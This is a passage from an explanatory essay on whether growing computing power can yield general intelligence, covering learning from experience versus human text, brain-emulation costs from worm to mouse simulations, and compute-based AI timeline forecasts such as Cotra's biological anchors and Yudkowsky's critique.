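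Reinforcement learning could take so little compute here because the language model already solved some of the problems. A policy gradient can strengthen a successful action only after the agent has tried it, and learning from human text makes the model succeed often enough for this to work. Learning from human text also makes useful mutations more common when language models propose them.

### How much of this is simulation?

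All these agents learn by acting in an environment that runs on a computer, but they owe very different amounts to people:

| System | Where it practises | What people supply |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | A board game | The rules |
| Hide-and-seek and XLand agents | A simple physical world | The world, its objects and the types of goal |
| OpenAI's robot hand | Many variations of a simulated hand | The simulator and a method for solving the cube |
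| Dreamer 4's agent | A learned version of Minecraft | 2,500 hours of recorded play |
| AlphaProof | A proof checker | About 100,000 proofs, and problems to solve |
| Language models | Real software and problems with known answers | A vast amount of text, the tasks and the tests |

In the original argument for simulation, computing power replaces human knowledge. Simple agents start with almost nothing, and the simulated world makes them intelligent. AlphaZero and the hide-and-seek and XLand agents fit that description, but their abilities were narrow. Language models have much broader abilities, but most of that breadth came from text. The proof checkers and software they practise on aren't really simulations, because they don't imitate anything. The success of language models is therefore good evidence for trial and error as a second stage of training, but weak evidence that a simulated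 world could replace the initial training on text.

Silver and Sutton expect agents to learn less from human data and more from their own experience. They argue that useful human data is running out, and that an agent that only imitates people cannot discover what people don't know. They predict an "era of experience" in which agents will learn continuously over months or years, with rewards based on measurable results instead of a person's opinion of their actions. A health assistant, for example, might learn from its user's heart rate and sleep. They also argue that an agent trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might explain physical events by spirits, and could correct itself only by making predictions and testing them.

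Most of the experience in their examples comes from the real world, where events such as a user's sleep can't be sped up, so faster computers can help only so much. A simulation doesn't have this limit, and Silver's company plans to use one.

### A billion dollars without human data

Silver led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero at DeepMind, and now runs Ineffable Intelligence in London. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*, reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion. Google Cloud will supply its computers, and in their joint announcement (Google Cloud, 2026), Ineffable describes its goal as a "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge from its own experience, without relying on human data. The company expects it to rediscover language, science, mathematics and technology, and then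 go beyond them.

Ineffable Intelligence so far has "grand ambitions and no product", according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin explain why Sequoia Capital invested in the company. They describe an agent that learns without pre-training or imitation, from the consequences of its actions "in a world built to teach it". *On a Mission to Make First Contact with Superintelligence*, also written by investors (Sriramagiri, Persson and colleagues), compares this with evolution, which had no existing intelligence to copy. NVIDIA, another partner, hopes that agents that learn by trial and error can "convert computation into new knowledge". This is very close to the original argument for simulation, with reinforcement learning in place of selection.

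Huang and Lin's main evidence is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned without human games. They write that removing human data raised its Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, from about 3,700 to more than 5,000. But AlphaGo Zero also had a better algorithm and network than the earlier program. In DeepMind's tests, AlphaGo Master, which shared those improvements but started from human games, reached 4,858, compared with 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero. So removing human data accounts for at most about 330 points of the roughly 1,450-point gain. Removing it still helped, or at least did no harm, which is striking. However, Go has exact rules and a clear winner, and a simulated world in which an agent could rediscover chemistry would need far more than that.

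Ineffable's $1.1 billion also limits how much experience its agents can have. At the construction cost of the New Carlisle data centre, it buys about 3.3 × 10^27 FLOP, or three and a half times the computing used for GPT-6 Astra. If an agent's brain needs 10^15 FLOP/s and simulating its world takes no computing, that is enough for 105,000 years of experience, or some 5,000 lives of 20 years. This is only about eight times as much experience as OpenAI's robot hand needed for the Rubik's cube, whereas humans developed language, science and technology over billions of lives. Ineffable must therefore use much smaller networks, raise much more money, or find algorithms that learn far more from each year of experience than people and their cultures did.

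It is also hard to keep human knowledge out completely. People have to build the worlds or the program that generates them, and if they use a world model like Genie, human data comes back in through the video it was trained on. A population of agents might invent its own language, but it wouldn't be English, so the agents would need some contact with people before anyone could use what they had discovered. Silver and Sutton allow for such contact, pointing out that a dog learns entirely from experience even though people are part of that experience.

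### A world too big to simulate

Sutton and Javed, who founded the company Oak Lab in Toronto, doubt that simulations built by people can ever be enough. Their reason is the *big world hypothesis*. *AI Seminar Series 2023*, Amii's introduction to a talk by Javed, describes it as the idea that for many problems, the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent.

Faster computers don't remove this difference, because the world contains the computers. Javed gives the example of the world's two largest AI systems, which cannot fully model each other because they are equally complex. As computing power grows, each agent becomes more capable, but so do the other agents it deals with. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that "the world is infinitely complex and any simulation of it is microscopic", and gave the wear in a robot's motors and other people's thoughts as examples of things no simulation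 would get right. An agent must therefore rely on approximations and keep adjusting them to the part of the world it is in.

Sutton and Javed favour a form of simulation in which each agent learns its own model of the world and practises inside it, because the agent can then correct the model whenever it turns out to be wrong. DeepMind's MuZero learned a model and planned with it for Go, chess and Atari games in 2019, and V-JEPA 2 does so for robot arms, so Sutton's claim that nobody has yet built such a system is too strong. Javed's narrower claim, that no system plans with abstract concepts it has discovered for itself, is easier to defend.

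Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) expressed the idea mathematically in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*. Reinforcement learning usually treats the agent and its environment as separate, so in principle the agent could grow larger than its world. The paper makes the agent part of the environment instead. Its example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. These rules are enough to run any computer program, so a patch of the grid can be an agent that senses and acts through the cells along its border. Because the patch is finite and the grid is infinite, there is always some behaviour the agent can't produce, however large it is.

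They then define a quantity called *interactivity*, which measures how well an agent keeps adapting:

interactivity = *K*(future behaviour) − *K*(future behaviour, given past behaviour)

*K* is the length of the shortest program that would produce the behaviour. If an agent's future takes 1,000 bits to describe from scratch but only 200 bits given its past, its interactivity is 800. A high score requires complex behaviour that follows from experience. An agent that repeats one action forever scores close to zero because a very short program describes its future. So does an agent that acts at random, because knowing its past doesn't make its future any easier to describe.

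No program can calculate *K* in general, so Lewandowski and colleagues replace it with prediction errors. Their score is how much lower a predictor's error is if it continues learning than if it stops now. They prove that an agent seeking the highest score is always limited by its capacity, and that if it ever stops learning, it does worse than it could.

The proof is a weak objection to simulation. An agent that stops learning scores zero by definition, because the two predictors are then the same. This shows that learning must never end for at least one goal, but not that playing chess, curing diseases or doing science is such a goal. The proof also does not show how much a limited agent loses. Chess has more than 10^40 possible positions, so AlphaZero cannot store the best move for each, yet it still beats every human.

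The experiment in the same paper gives some support to Silver's side. The agent had no outside world and observed only its own actions. Its task never ended, because whenever it learned to predict itself, it had to change its behaviour to keep scoring. Standard deep networks soon failed at this, while simpler networks without the usual non-linear steps kept going and did better with more layers. A very small simulation can therefore make continual learning necessary, much as self-play did for AlphaZero on a board of 64 squares. However, the experiment doesn't show that the agent learns anything useful, since the successful networks produced only slowly changing waves.

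The two companies' plans lead to different predictions. If Ineffable is right, agents that learn without human data will keep improving as their computing power grows, and the skills they learn in artificial worlds will carry over to real problems. If Sutton and Javed are right, such agents will do well in their simulator but fail when something unexpected happens, unless they keep learning, and faster computers will not prevent this. They see the learning algorithm as the main obstacle. In The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, Sutton calls current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient". When a current network learns from one new example at a time, it tends to overwrite what it learned before. Sutton and Javed propose letting each connection change at its own speed and continually adding new, random units to the network.

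Oak Lab is also counting on better hardware. It aims to build a mind with a trillion parameters that runs on 20 watts, which Javed thinks is possible in five to ten years. Sutton assumes in his estimate that computers improve a hundredfold in a decade. If chips continue to become 30% to 40% more energy-efficient each year, they will improve 14-fold to 29-fold in that time, and better algorithms would have to make up the difference.

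Many researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind see no need to choose between human data and experience. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* reports that they still expect language models to achieve a lot. In *Thoughts on Sutton*, the podcaster Dwarkesh argues that imitation and reinforcement learning complement each other, because a model of what people do is a good starting point for learning how the world works. The results so far favour this view, since AlphaProof and the reasoning models all began with human data. These results don't show that human data is necessary, because nobody has yet trained an agent without it using a comparable amount of computing power.

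The big world hypothesis also allows for an agent that starts learning in a simulation and continues in the real world. In the podcast, Javed asked whether people from 1,000 years ago could pick up modern skills, and Sutton agreed that their brains were fundamentally the same as ours. Those brains evolved in a world without algebra or aeroplanes, yet they can learn about both. Similarly, an agent trained in a simulation that leaves out most of reality might still learn quickly in the real world. XLand's agents showed a little of this ability when they got through unfamiliar games by experimenting, but those games were made from the same objects and rules as the ones they had practised.

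## Would simulating a brain need less computing than simulating evolution?

Simulated evolution and trial-and-error learning both search for a mind that works. Brain emulation copies one that already exists, so it needs far less computing. Running even a fairly detailed model of a human brain for a year would take about 3 × 10^29 FLOP, while the evolution anchor is 10^41 FLOP, some 300 billion times as much.

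Simulating a brain avoids evolution's search only if a scan of that brain captures what evolution, growth and a lifetime of experience put into it. Programmers have to guess whatever the scan misses or find it by searching.

### How much detail is enough?

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 estimates for a human brain ran from 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s in all, as Zanichelli and colleagues report, because nobody knew how much biological detail an emulation needs. For three of the levels, AI Impacts also lists the year in which they expected a supercomputer to be fast enough:

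| Level | What the program keeps track of | FLOP/s | Expected year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking network | When each neuron fires and how strongly it affects the neurons it connects to | 10^18 | 2019 |
| Electrophysiology | Also the voltages and electric currents in the different parts of each neuron | 10^22 | 2033 |
| Metabolome | Also the concentrations of chemicals in and around the cells | 10^25 | 2044 |

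Brain simulation assumes that detail below some level doesn't affect how the brain behaves. A program can imitate an old computer by tracking its bits, without calculating the currents in its transistors. If brains have no such level, or if it is deep in their chemistry, a coarser model will behave differently from the brain, however fast the computer is.

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) estimates how much computing power would be enough to do the brain's tasks as well as the brain does, by any method. One approach is to count the signals that pass through synapses, the connections between neurons. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each carries a signal every one to ten seconds on average, which makes 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second. At 1 to 100 FLOP per signal, the total is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith thought 10^15 FLOP/s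 was more likely than not to be enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that the tasks require more than 10^21 FLOP/s.

These figures are lower than most of Sandberg and Bostrom's because a program can match the brain's abilities without imitating its electric currents. However, Carlsmith warns that creating such a program may be very hard. Training usually takes far more computing than running the finished system. In one of Carlsmith's examples, training an image-recognition network took a billion times as much computation as classifying one image with it. Brain emulation needs a more detailed model, but the scan is supposed to replace the training.

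### One brain for one year

Running one brain for a year, or 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, takes

10^18 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 3 × 10^25 FLOP as a spiking network, and

10^22 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 3 × 10^29 FLOP with electrophysiology.

GPT-6 Astra's training run used as much computing as simulating the simpler brain for 30 years. The New Carlisle data centre has a peak speed of about 7 × 10^20 FLOP/s, enough to simulate 700 of the simpler brains in real time, or one of the more detailed brains at a fourteenth of real speed. With the site's construction cost spread over five years, a simulated year costs about $10 million for the simpler brain and about $100 billion for the detailed one. If performance per dollar keeps rising by 32% to 49% a year, the cost of a simulated year of the detailed brain will fall to $100 million in 17 to 25 years.

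Memory makes simulating a brain harder than these sums suggest. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse brain needs about 10^14 FLOP/s and one to two terabytes of memory. A single modern chip is fast enough, but even the chips with the most memory hold only 288 gigabytes, so the simulation needs four to seven chips that constantly exchange signals. Supercomputer memory has also grown more slowly than processing power. El Capitan, from 2024, has 42,400 times the processing power of Japan's Earth Simulator of 2004 but only 540 times the memory.

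Better programming can recover some of the loss. Most programs update every synapse about 10,000 times per simulated second, even though most synapses are idle. Updating them only when a signal arrives could cut the computing needed by a couple of orders of magnitude, though this works less well for detailed neuron models, whose voltages change constantly.

### What a scan leaves out

To map a brain's wiring, researchers slice it extremely thinly after death, photograph the slices with an electron microscope, and trace each neuron from slice to slice. The wiring diagram is called a *connectome*. AI now does most of the tracing, which has helped cut the cost from about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. Growth in computing therefore helps indirectly with scanning.

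At $100 each, a human brain's 86 billion neurons would still cost $8.6 trillion. The largest piece of human brain that anyone has imaged in enough detail is about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of a whole brain. It contains some 16,000 cells. The first release included only 104 cells that people had checked, and each took more than three and a half hours. At that rate, checking a whole brain would take 150 million years of full-time work. A recent AI system reportedly makes checking 84 times faster, which would reduce the total to nearly two million years.

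A complete connectome would still lack much of the information needed to model a brain. Electron microscope images show where neurons connect, but give little information about the molecules that determine how each neuron responds. The size of a synapse does help predict its strength, at least in one part of the mouse brain. To learn how neurons behave, researchers have to record them in a living animal, and nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once while distinguishing each one. The best recordings cover about half of a worm's neurons and about 1% of a mouse's. Light scatters in brain tissue, so microscopes can't resolve individual cells deep inside a mouse's brain.

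Modellers adjust the unknown values in a brain model until its activity resembles recorded brain activity. Many different sets of values can produce similar activity, so a good match doesn't prove that the values are right, and the model may be wrong in situations the recordings didn't cover.

This adjustment brings back some of the search that emulation was supposed to avoid. Suppose a team needed 1,000 trial runs of a human brain, each lasting 20 simulated years. If the brain were simulated as a spiking network, the runs would take 6 × 10^29 FLOP in total, about as much as the largest AI training run might use in 2030. That is still far less than rerunning evolution would take, but the number of trials is a guess, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no reliable way to estimate what this stage requires.

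### A worm with 302 neurons

The nematode *C. elegans* is a good test of whether computing power is the obstacle. Any laptop has enough power to simulate its nervous system, and biologists published its wiring in 1986, after 15 years of tracing neurons by hand. Yet the wiring diagram and a fast computer have not been enough to produce an accurate digital worm.

OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, has a simulated worm that can crawl. Its neurons drive its muscles, but as Zanichelli and colleagues described it in 2025, its body sent no signals back to the neurons. BAAIWorm, from 2024, includes this feedback. It models 136 of the worm's neurons in detail, along with 96 muscles and the surrounding fluid, and the simulated worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical as real worms do. But its builders adjusted the properties of the synapses until the network's activity matched recordings.

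In the same year, Quilee Simeon and colleagues trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, without using the wiring. The best networks could predict a worm's neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. Predicting two minutes would take about 30 times as much data, or recordings from some 8,400 worms.

A 2023 experiment by Francesco Randi and colleagues helps explain why the wiring alone isn't enough. They used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and measured how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often took different paths from those predicted from the connectome, because neurons also release chemicals that affect cells they have no direct connection to. The simulations that Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed leave out an important group of these chemicals. As many as half of the synaptic connections can also differ from one worm to another.

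Real worms learn to prefer smells they associate with food and to avoid those they associate with harm. BAAIWorm's movement towards a chemical is realistic, but it is a fixed response, so it isn't adaptive in the sense of improving with experience. OpenWorm hasn't reproduced learning either.

### Flies with real wiring

In 2024, researchers published a full connectome of the adult fruit fly brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned it into a spiking network with about 50 million connections. They fitted only one number, the overall strength of the synapses, using a known response to sugar. The model matched 91% of 164 experimental results, such as which neurons respond when a fly tastes something or cleans its antennae.

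This is the best evidence so far that wiring contains much of the information an emulation needs. However, the tests concentrated on two well-studied circuits, and the model's neurons stayed silent until stimulated. The model predicted neural activity and its links to behaviour, but it had no body and couldn't learn.

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems, where Shiu is head of engineering, connected this model to a simulated body. The company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a cycle that repeats every 15 milliseconds. Contact with virtual food or dust activates the matching sensory neurons, the brain model calculates a response, and a few of its output neurons steer the body. The fly walks to food, stops to groom itself and then eats.

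The brain model controls less of the simulated fly's movement than a viewer might think. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons carrying commands from the brain to the body, and Eon uses only a handful. The team chose by hand how strongly each one affects movement. Separate programs, trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. Eon Systems acknowledges that learning is largely missing and that the demonstration doesn't prove that structure alone is enough.

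Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington soon showed that a virtual fly can walk using a worm's connectome. Walking is therefore weak evidence that a simulation has reproduced a fly's brain. According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the group attached the worm's connectome to the virtual fly's body and used reinforcement learning to train another network to translate between them. The neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga said that a random network might also have produced Eon's walking fly, and Shiu agreed that it was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

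The right wiring may still help. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used the fly connectome as the controller of a simulated fly and trained it by reinforcement learning. The controller learned several kinds of movement with less practice than the other networks they tested. This counts as adaptive behaviour because the controller improved through experience. But the experience was artificial, and the training supplied what the connectome lacked, so the resulting reinforcement learning agent has a fly's wiring but falls short of being a copy of a fly.

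An emulation may also have to include the nerves outside the brain. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes a map of a fly's entire nervous system, published in *Nature* in June 2026. It suggests that many local circuits share the control of behaviour.

### Mouse and human brains on supercomputers

With mammals, researchers have simulated far more neurons but know much less about how they connect. These are some of the largest simulations:

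| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Speed compared with real time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-sized cerebellum, K computer | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | 578 times slower | Activity, including that behind an eye reflex |
| Digital Twin Brain, 14,012 graphics processors | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 65 to 119 times slower | Activity fitted to brain scans |
| Mouse cortex, Fugaku | 9 million | 26 billion | 32 times slower | Activity at rest |

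The mouse cortex simulation announced by the University of Electro-Communications (2025) in Tokyo and its partners is by far the most detailed. According to *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025), it divides each neuron into a tree of connected compartments. The Allen Institute, one of the partners, describes the output as the activity of a cortex in its resting state. The simulated cortex had no task to perform and no body to control. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute told GeekWire that similar simulations on the scale of a monkey's brain were now within reach, but that making them biologically realistic would take much more experimental data.

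The run also allows a rough check of the 2008 estimates. Carlsmith puts Fugaku's speed at about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s. If the simulation had the whole machine, about 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP were available per neuron for each simulated second. At that rate, simulating 86 billion neurons in real time would need about 10^23 FLOP/s, ten times Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for electrophysiology. The program probably used only part of the machine's capacity.

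The Digital Twin Brain has as many neurons as a person, but its cortical neurons have about 1,000 incoming connections each, while real ones average about 10,000. Its builders estimated the wiring from scans that show how regions connect, with each point covering a cube three millimetres wide. After they tuned the model to a volunteer's brain scans, its activity correlated at 0.75 with the real signals across the cortex. After further training, it also predicted people's emotional ratings of pictures moderately well. Neither result shows that it thinks like a person, because the builders fitted the model to human data both times.

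A team at Germany's Jülich Research Centre plans to go further, simulating about 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, roughly the size of the human cortex. Futurism reports that the team will use the JUPITER supercomputer. NVIDIA's *At ISC, JUPITER Shows What Exascale Science Looks Like* describes JUPITER as Europe's first exascale machine, meaning that it reaches 10^18 FLOP/s, the speed Sandberg and Bostrom gave for simulating a human brain as a spiking network. But no one has mapped all the connections in a human brain, so the model can have a realistic number of connections but can't reproduce any particular person's.

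Even a perfect scan would not be enough to build an emulation that learns. The hardware estimates by Zanichelli and colleagues leave out the lasting changes in synapses that store memories. A human brain emulated at that level might remember its past, but it could not form new memories. To make it learn, programmers would need rules for how each kind of synapse changes with experience, and those changes are very hard to measure in living tissue.

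## Can growth in computing power predict when intelligence appears?

A forecaster can extend a graph of computing power and read off the year when a project could afford 10^41 FLOP, or any other amount. That year is a forecast for AI only if reaching the amount has something to do with intelligence appearing. Someone who makes such a forecast could be claiming any of three things:

- *Compute is necessary.* Nobody will build general AI with less than this amount.
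- *Compute is sufficient, given a known method.* A project that has a working method and this much compute will succeed.
- *Compute sets a latest date.* By the time anyone can afford this amount, somebody will probably have built general AI, by this method or a cheaper one.

An amount of computing power can be sufficient to produce intelligence without being necessary or setting a latest date for when intelligence appears. Suppose a rerun of evolution that took 10^41 FLOP would work. That amount would be sufficient, but not necessary if a better method needed a billionth as much. It would set a latest date only if computers eventually became that powerful.

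There is some historical support for a modest version of the first claim. Epoch AI points out that researchers proposed many of deep learning's successful algorithms decades before they had enough computing power to make them competitive. Too little computing power can therefore hold back a good method, but we can't infer from this history how much an unknown method will need.

### Six biological guesses

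Cotra's 2020 report, the source of the evolution anchor, is the best-known forecast of this kind. Ahuja and Schmidt cite a 2023 survey on the timing of transformative AI in which people deferred to the report more often than to any other source except their own judgement.

Cotra asked how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020, and when a project could afford it. She treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible, and used six biological comparisons, or anchors, to estimate the compute:

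| Anchor | What training would take | Central estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What a brain does from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network learning tasks of up to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network learning tasks of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
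| Long horizon | A brain-sized network learning tasks of 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | What all nervous systems in our evolutionary past did | 10^41 | 10% |

She kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that all six estimates were much too low.

The *horizon* is roughly how long a model has to work before its trainers can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. They can check a prediction of the next word almost immediately, but a plan for running a company might take years to judge. Cotra considered the horizon her largest source of uncertainty.

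The lifetime anchor needed the largest adjustment. At 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain does only about 10^24 FLOP in 32 years, ten times what it took to train AlphaStar. Cotra thought this estimate was far too low, because the things people build are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts, and because it would imply that a program like AlphaStar had a good chance of transforming the world.

To estimate what projects could afford, Cotra assumed that the price of compute would halve about every 2.5 years until it had fallen by a factor of a million. She also assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years, and that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest country's GDP. These assumptions gave about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. She rounded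 the central date to 2050.

The evolution anchor had little influence on that date. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 retrospective, reports that the forecast barely changes if one keeps only the anchor based on a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days. So although this was the most influential forecast to include a rerun of evolution, it didn't depend on anyone carrying one out.

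### Twenty watts

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) rejected the whole method. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that general AI will appear once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy too differently for the comparison to be meaningful. Yudkowsky argued that they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation seems more reasonable only because we know less about how either turns computation into intelligence.

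In his account, when AI appears depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the available computing power. He illustrated the problem with a joke that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if that were exactly true, nobody could calculate when the world would end without knowing today's minimum.

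Yudkowsky also argued that an estimate based on evolution is more likely to be too high than too low. Such an estimate is appealing because it can be made without knowing how to design a mind. But people rarely lose knowledge, and learning more about design tends to reduce the compute they need. Anyone could therefore have predicted that the evolution figure was too high, even without knowing that gradient descent would be the better method.

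Cotra did account for better algorithms, but only as a steady reduction in the compute needed. Yudkowsky tested this assumption against the past. It implies that a programmer with only the techniques of 2006, but 8 to 16 times the computing power of AlphaGo, could have matched professional Go players. This is hard to believe, because researchers in 2006 were only beginning to train networks with several layers. A new method can make a task possible that previously could not have been done with any affordable amount of compute.

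The comparison with 20 watts is a good reason not to use 10^41 FLOP as a central estimate. It is a less convincing argument against measuring compute at all, because AI systems have improved fairly consistently as developers trained them with more compute. But developers saw this pattern in neural networks trained by gradient descent, mostly on human data, and it may not hold for evolved creatures.

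### The far end of the range

Karnofsky's *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* had already proposed a different way to read Cotra's report, which his organisation commissioned. He agreed that developers almost certainly won't build transformative AI by the brute-force training she described, and that compute probably isn't the only obstacle, since they might, for example, be unable to give a model enough practice at the tasks that matter. He valued the report for the bounds it puts on timelines. On her projections, developers could afford some of the largest training runs anyone could imagine needing by 2060, and they would have had 40 years to solve the other problems. He therefore put the chance of transformative AI at 50% by 2060 and two in three by 2100.

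This claim concerns the latest date by which intelligence would appear, so much of Yudkowsky's criticism does not refute it. If the figure based on evolution is predictably too high, it may still be useful as an upper limit.

Even a rough, distant limit carries some information, because the probabilities change far less than the limit does when it is raised. In the online debate over Yudkowsky's essay, one commenter doubted that the argument would change at all if the limit were 17 orders of magnitude higher, and another replied that it would. Suppose we know only that the compute needed lies somewhere between what projects can afford now and some upper limit, and we treat every order of magnitude in between as equally likely. If the range covers 20 orders of magnitude, each has a 5% chance of containing the answer. If it covers 40, each has a 2.5% chance. The second commenter considered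 this halving a large change, but it is small compared with the factor of 10^20 by which the limit has moved.

The next table applies this rule to a range that starts at 10^27 FLOP, about the amount used to train GPT-6 Astra. The last column uses the 2 × 10^33 FLOP that a fixed $40 billion budget might buy in 25 years.

| Assumed upper limit (FLOP) | Where the limit comes from | Chance for each order of magnitude | Chance that 2 × 10^33 is enough |
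|---|---|---|---|
| 10^41 | Cotra's evolution anchor | 7% | 45% |
| 10^51 | Shulman and Bostrom's most detailed neurons | 4% | 26% |
| 10^60 | The estimate for simulating molecules | 3% | 19% |

Under this rule, the chance of success in any year also depends on how fast compute is growing. With a limit of 10^41, the chance is about 5% a year if compute grows fivefold a year, but only a little over 1% if growth comes only from cheaper chips. If spending stops rising around 2030, a forecaster who uses this rule should expect AI either fairly soon or much later.

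These percentages reflect a lack of knowledge, so any real knowledge about a method should change them. One critic in the debate pointed out that four more orders of magnitude of computing power would not give brute-force evolution a 20% chance of working. The percentages can apply only to the chance that *some* method works, including methods nobody has thought of. They also assume that 10^41 FLOP is a real upper limit on the computation needed. It isn't one if a rerun of evolution would fail with that much computation because the programmer chose the wrong set of brain designs or left something important out of the simulated world.

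It would also have to become affordable. Karnofsky wrote that by 2100, on Cotra's projections, a project could afford as many computations as all animals in history have performed. But even if compute became a million times cheaper than it is at New Carlisle, a trillion dollars would buy only about 3 × 10^36 FLOP, some 30,000 times too little. Better algorithms would have to reduce the computation needed by the same factor. The date therefore depends on the growth of knowledge, which Yudkowsky said nobody could graph.

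According to Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Nostalgebraist made a related criticism that Cotra's model mostly restated an assumption that Moore's law would continue. If computing power grows forever, it will eventually be enough even for an absurd method such as simulating hundreds of millions of years of evolution. This objection applies more strongly to the argument for simulation than to Cotra's forecast, most of which rests on much smaller amounts of compute.

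### A curve for language models

With language models, forecasters can use a measured relationship between compute and performance, known as a *scaling law*. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted a formula to the results:

*L* = 1.69 + 406.4 / *N*^0.34 + 410.7 / *D*^0.28

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. *L* is the *loss*, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. The 1.69 represents the unpredictability of the text itself, which training cannot remove. Training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* FLOP.

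The team trained its model, Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. The formula predicts a loss of 1.94 for Chinchilla and 1.86 for a model trained with ten times as much compute, divided equally between more parameters and more text. This reduction raises the probability that the model typically assigns to the correct next token from about 14.4% to 15.5%. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues later found that the formula's constants were somewhat off, but a formula of the same form still fitted the data.

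Because the curve is smooth, developers can train small models to estimate how well a much larger one will predict text before paying to train it. This is the best evidence that compute can be sufficient, given a known method. According to Astral Codex Ten, scaling laws had mostly held up as of early 2026.

However, the formula predicts loss rather than intelligence. A one-point rise in the probability of the right token may come with a large improvement in programming or hardly any. Forecasting useful abilities therefore requires a second relationship, between compute and the tasks that AI can do.

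Economic models usually assume a link between computing power and what AI can do. In *GATE*, the compute used for training determines which tasks AI can automate, and the compute used to run the trained models determines how many digital workers can do them. Both are measured in *effective compute*, which counts an improvement in algorithms as extra compute. If a new algorithm halves the compute that a task needs, effective compute doubles. Epoch AI acknowledges that this reduces all algorithmic progress to one number, and that the model leaves out the availability and quality of data.

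Tom Davidson used a similar approach in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a research funder. His best guess was that training AI to do every cognitive task would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training it to do a fifth of them, weighted by economic value. Such models assume a relationship between compute and ability, so their forecasts can be no more reliable than that assumption.

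### Could evolved agents have one too?

Winfield wanted something like a scaling law for artificial creatures. In biology, Kleiber's law relates an animal's mass to the energy it uses, and on logarithmic axes the relationship is close to a straight line from micro-organisms to the largest animals. Winfield drew an imaginary version for simulated creatures, with the number of neurons on one axis and the energy needed to simulate and test them on the other. He had only one or two real data points, at the very bottom of the graph. Even a complete graph would not have shown what a creature could do with a given number of neurons.

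Channon's measurements in Geb are closer to what a forecaster needs, because they show how complexity rises with the size of the simulation. But he counted genes that help build a neural network, and nobody knows how that number relates to intelligence. The foraging experiments measured behaviour directly, but they covered only one simple skill.

Ability is also harder to measure in an evolving population than in a language model. Researchers can measure language models' loss on the same text, so they can compare models trained years apart. But an evolving creature's score depends on the other creatures around it. If hunters and prey both become faster, the hunters may score no higher than before even though they have improved.

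Researchers could get around this by removing creatures from their world and giving them all the same unfamiliar tasks, as DeepMind did when it tested its XLand agents on new games. They might evolve populations with 10^19, 10^21, 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP and compare the scores. At New Carlisle's construction cost, computing for the largest run would cost about $3 million if the program could use the chips efficiently. Steadily rising scores would be much better evidence for simulated evolution than the fact that evolution once worked on Earth.

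Using such a curve to predict what happens at 10^41 FLOP would still be very risky, because the curve would have to be extended by 16 orders of magnitude. By comparison, GPT-6 Astra's training run was only about three orders of magnitude larger than Chinchilla's.

### How the old forecasts turned out

Forecasters have often predicted advances in hardware more accurately than the arrival of machine intelligence. By Yudkowsky's account, Moravec estimated in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that the human brain performs about 10^13 operations per second. He predicted that supercomputers would reach that speed by about 2010 and that human-level AI would arrive at around the same time. Supercomputers reached it in 2008, but nothing close to human-level AI appeared with them.

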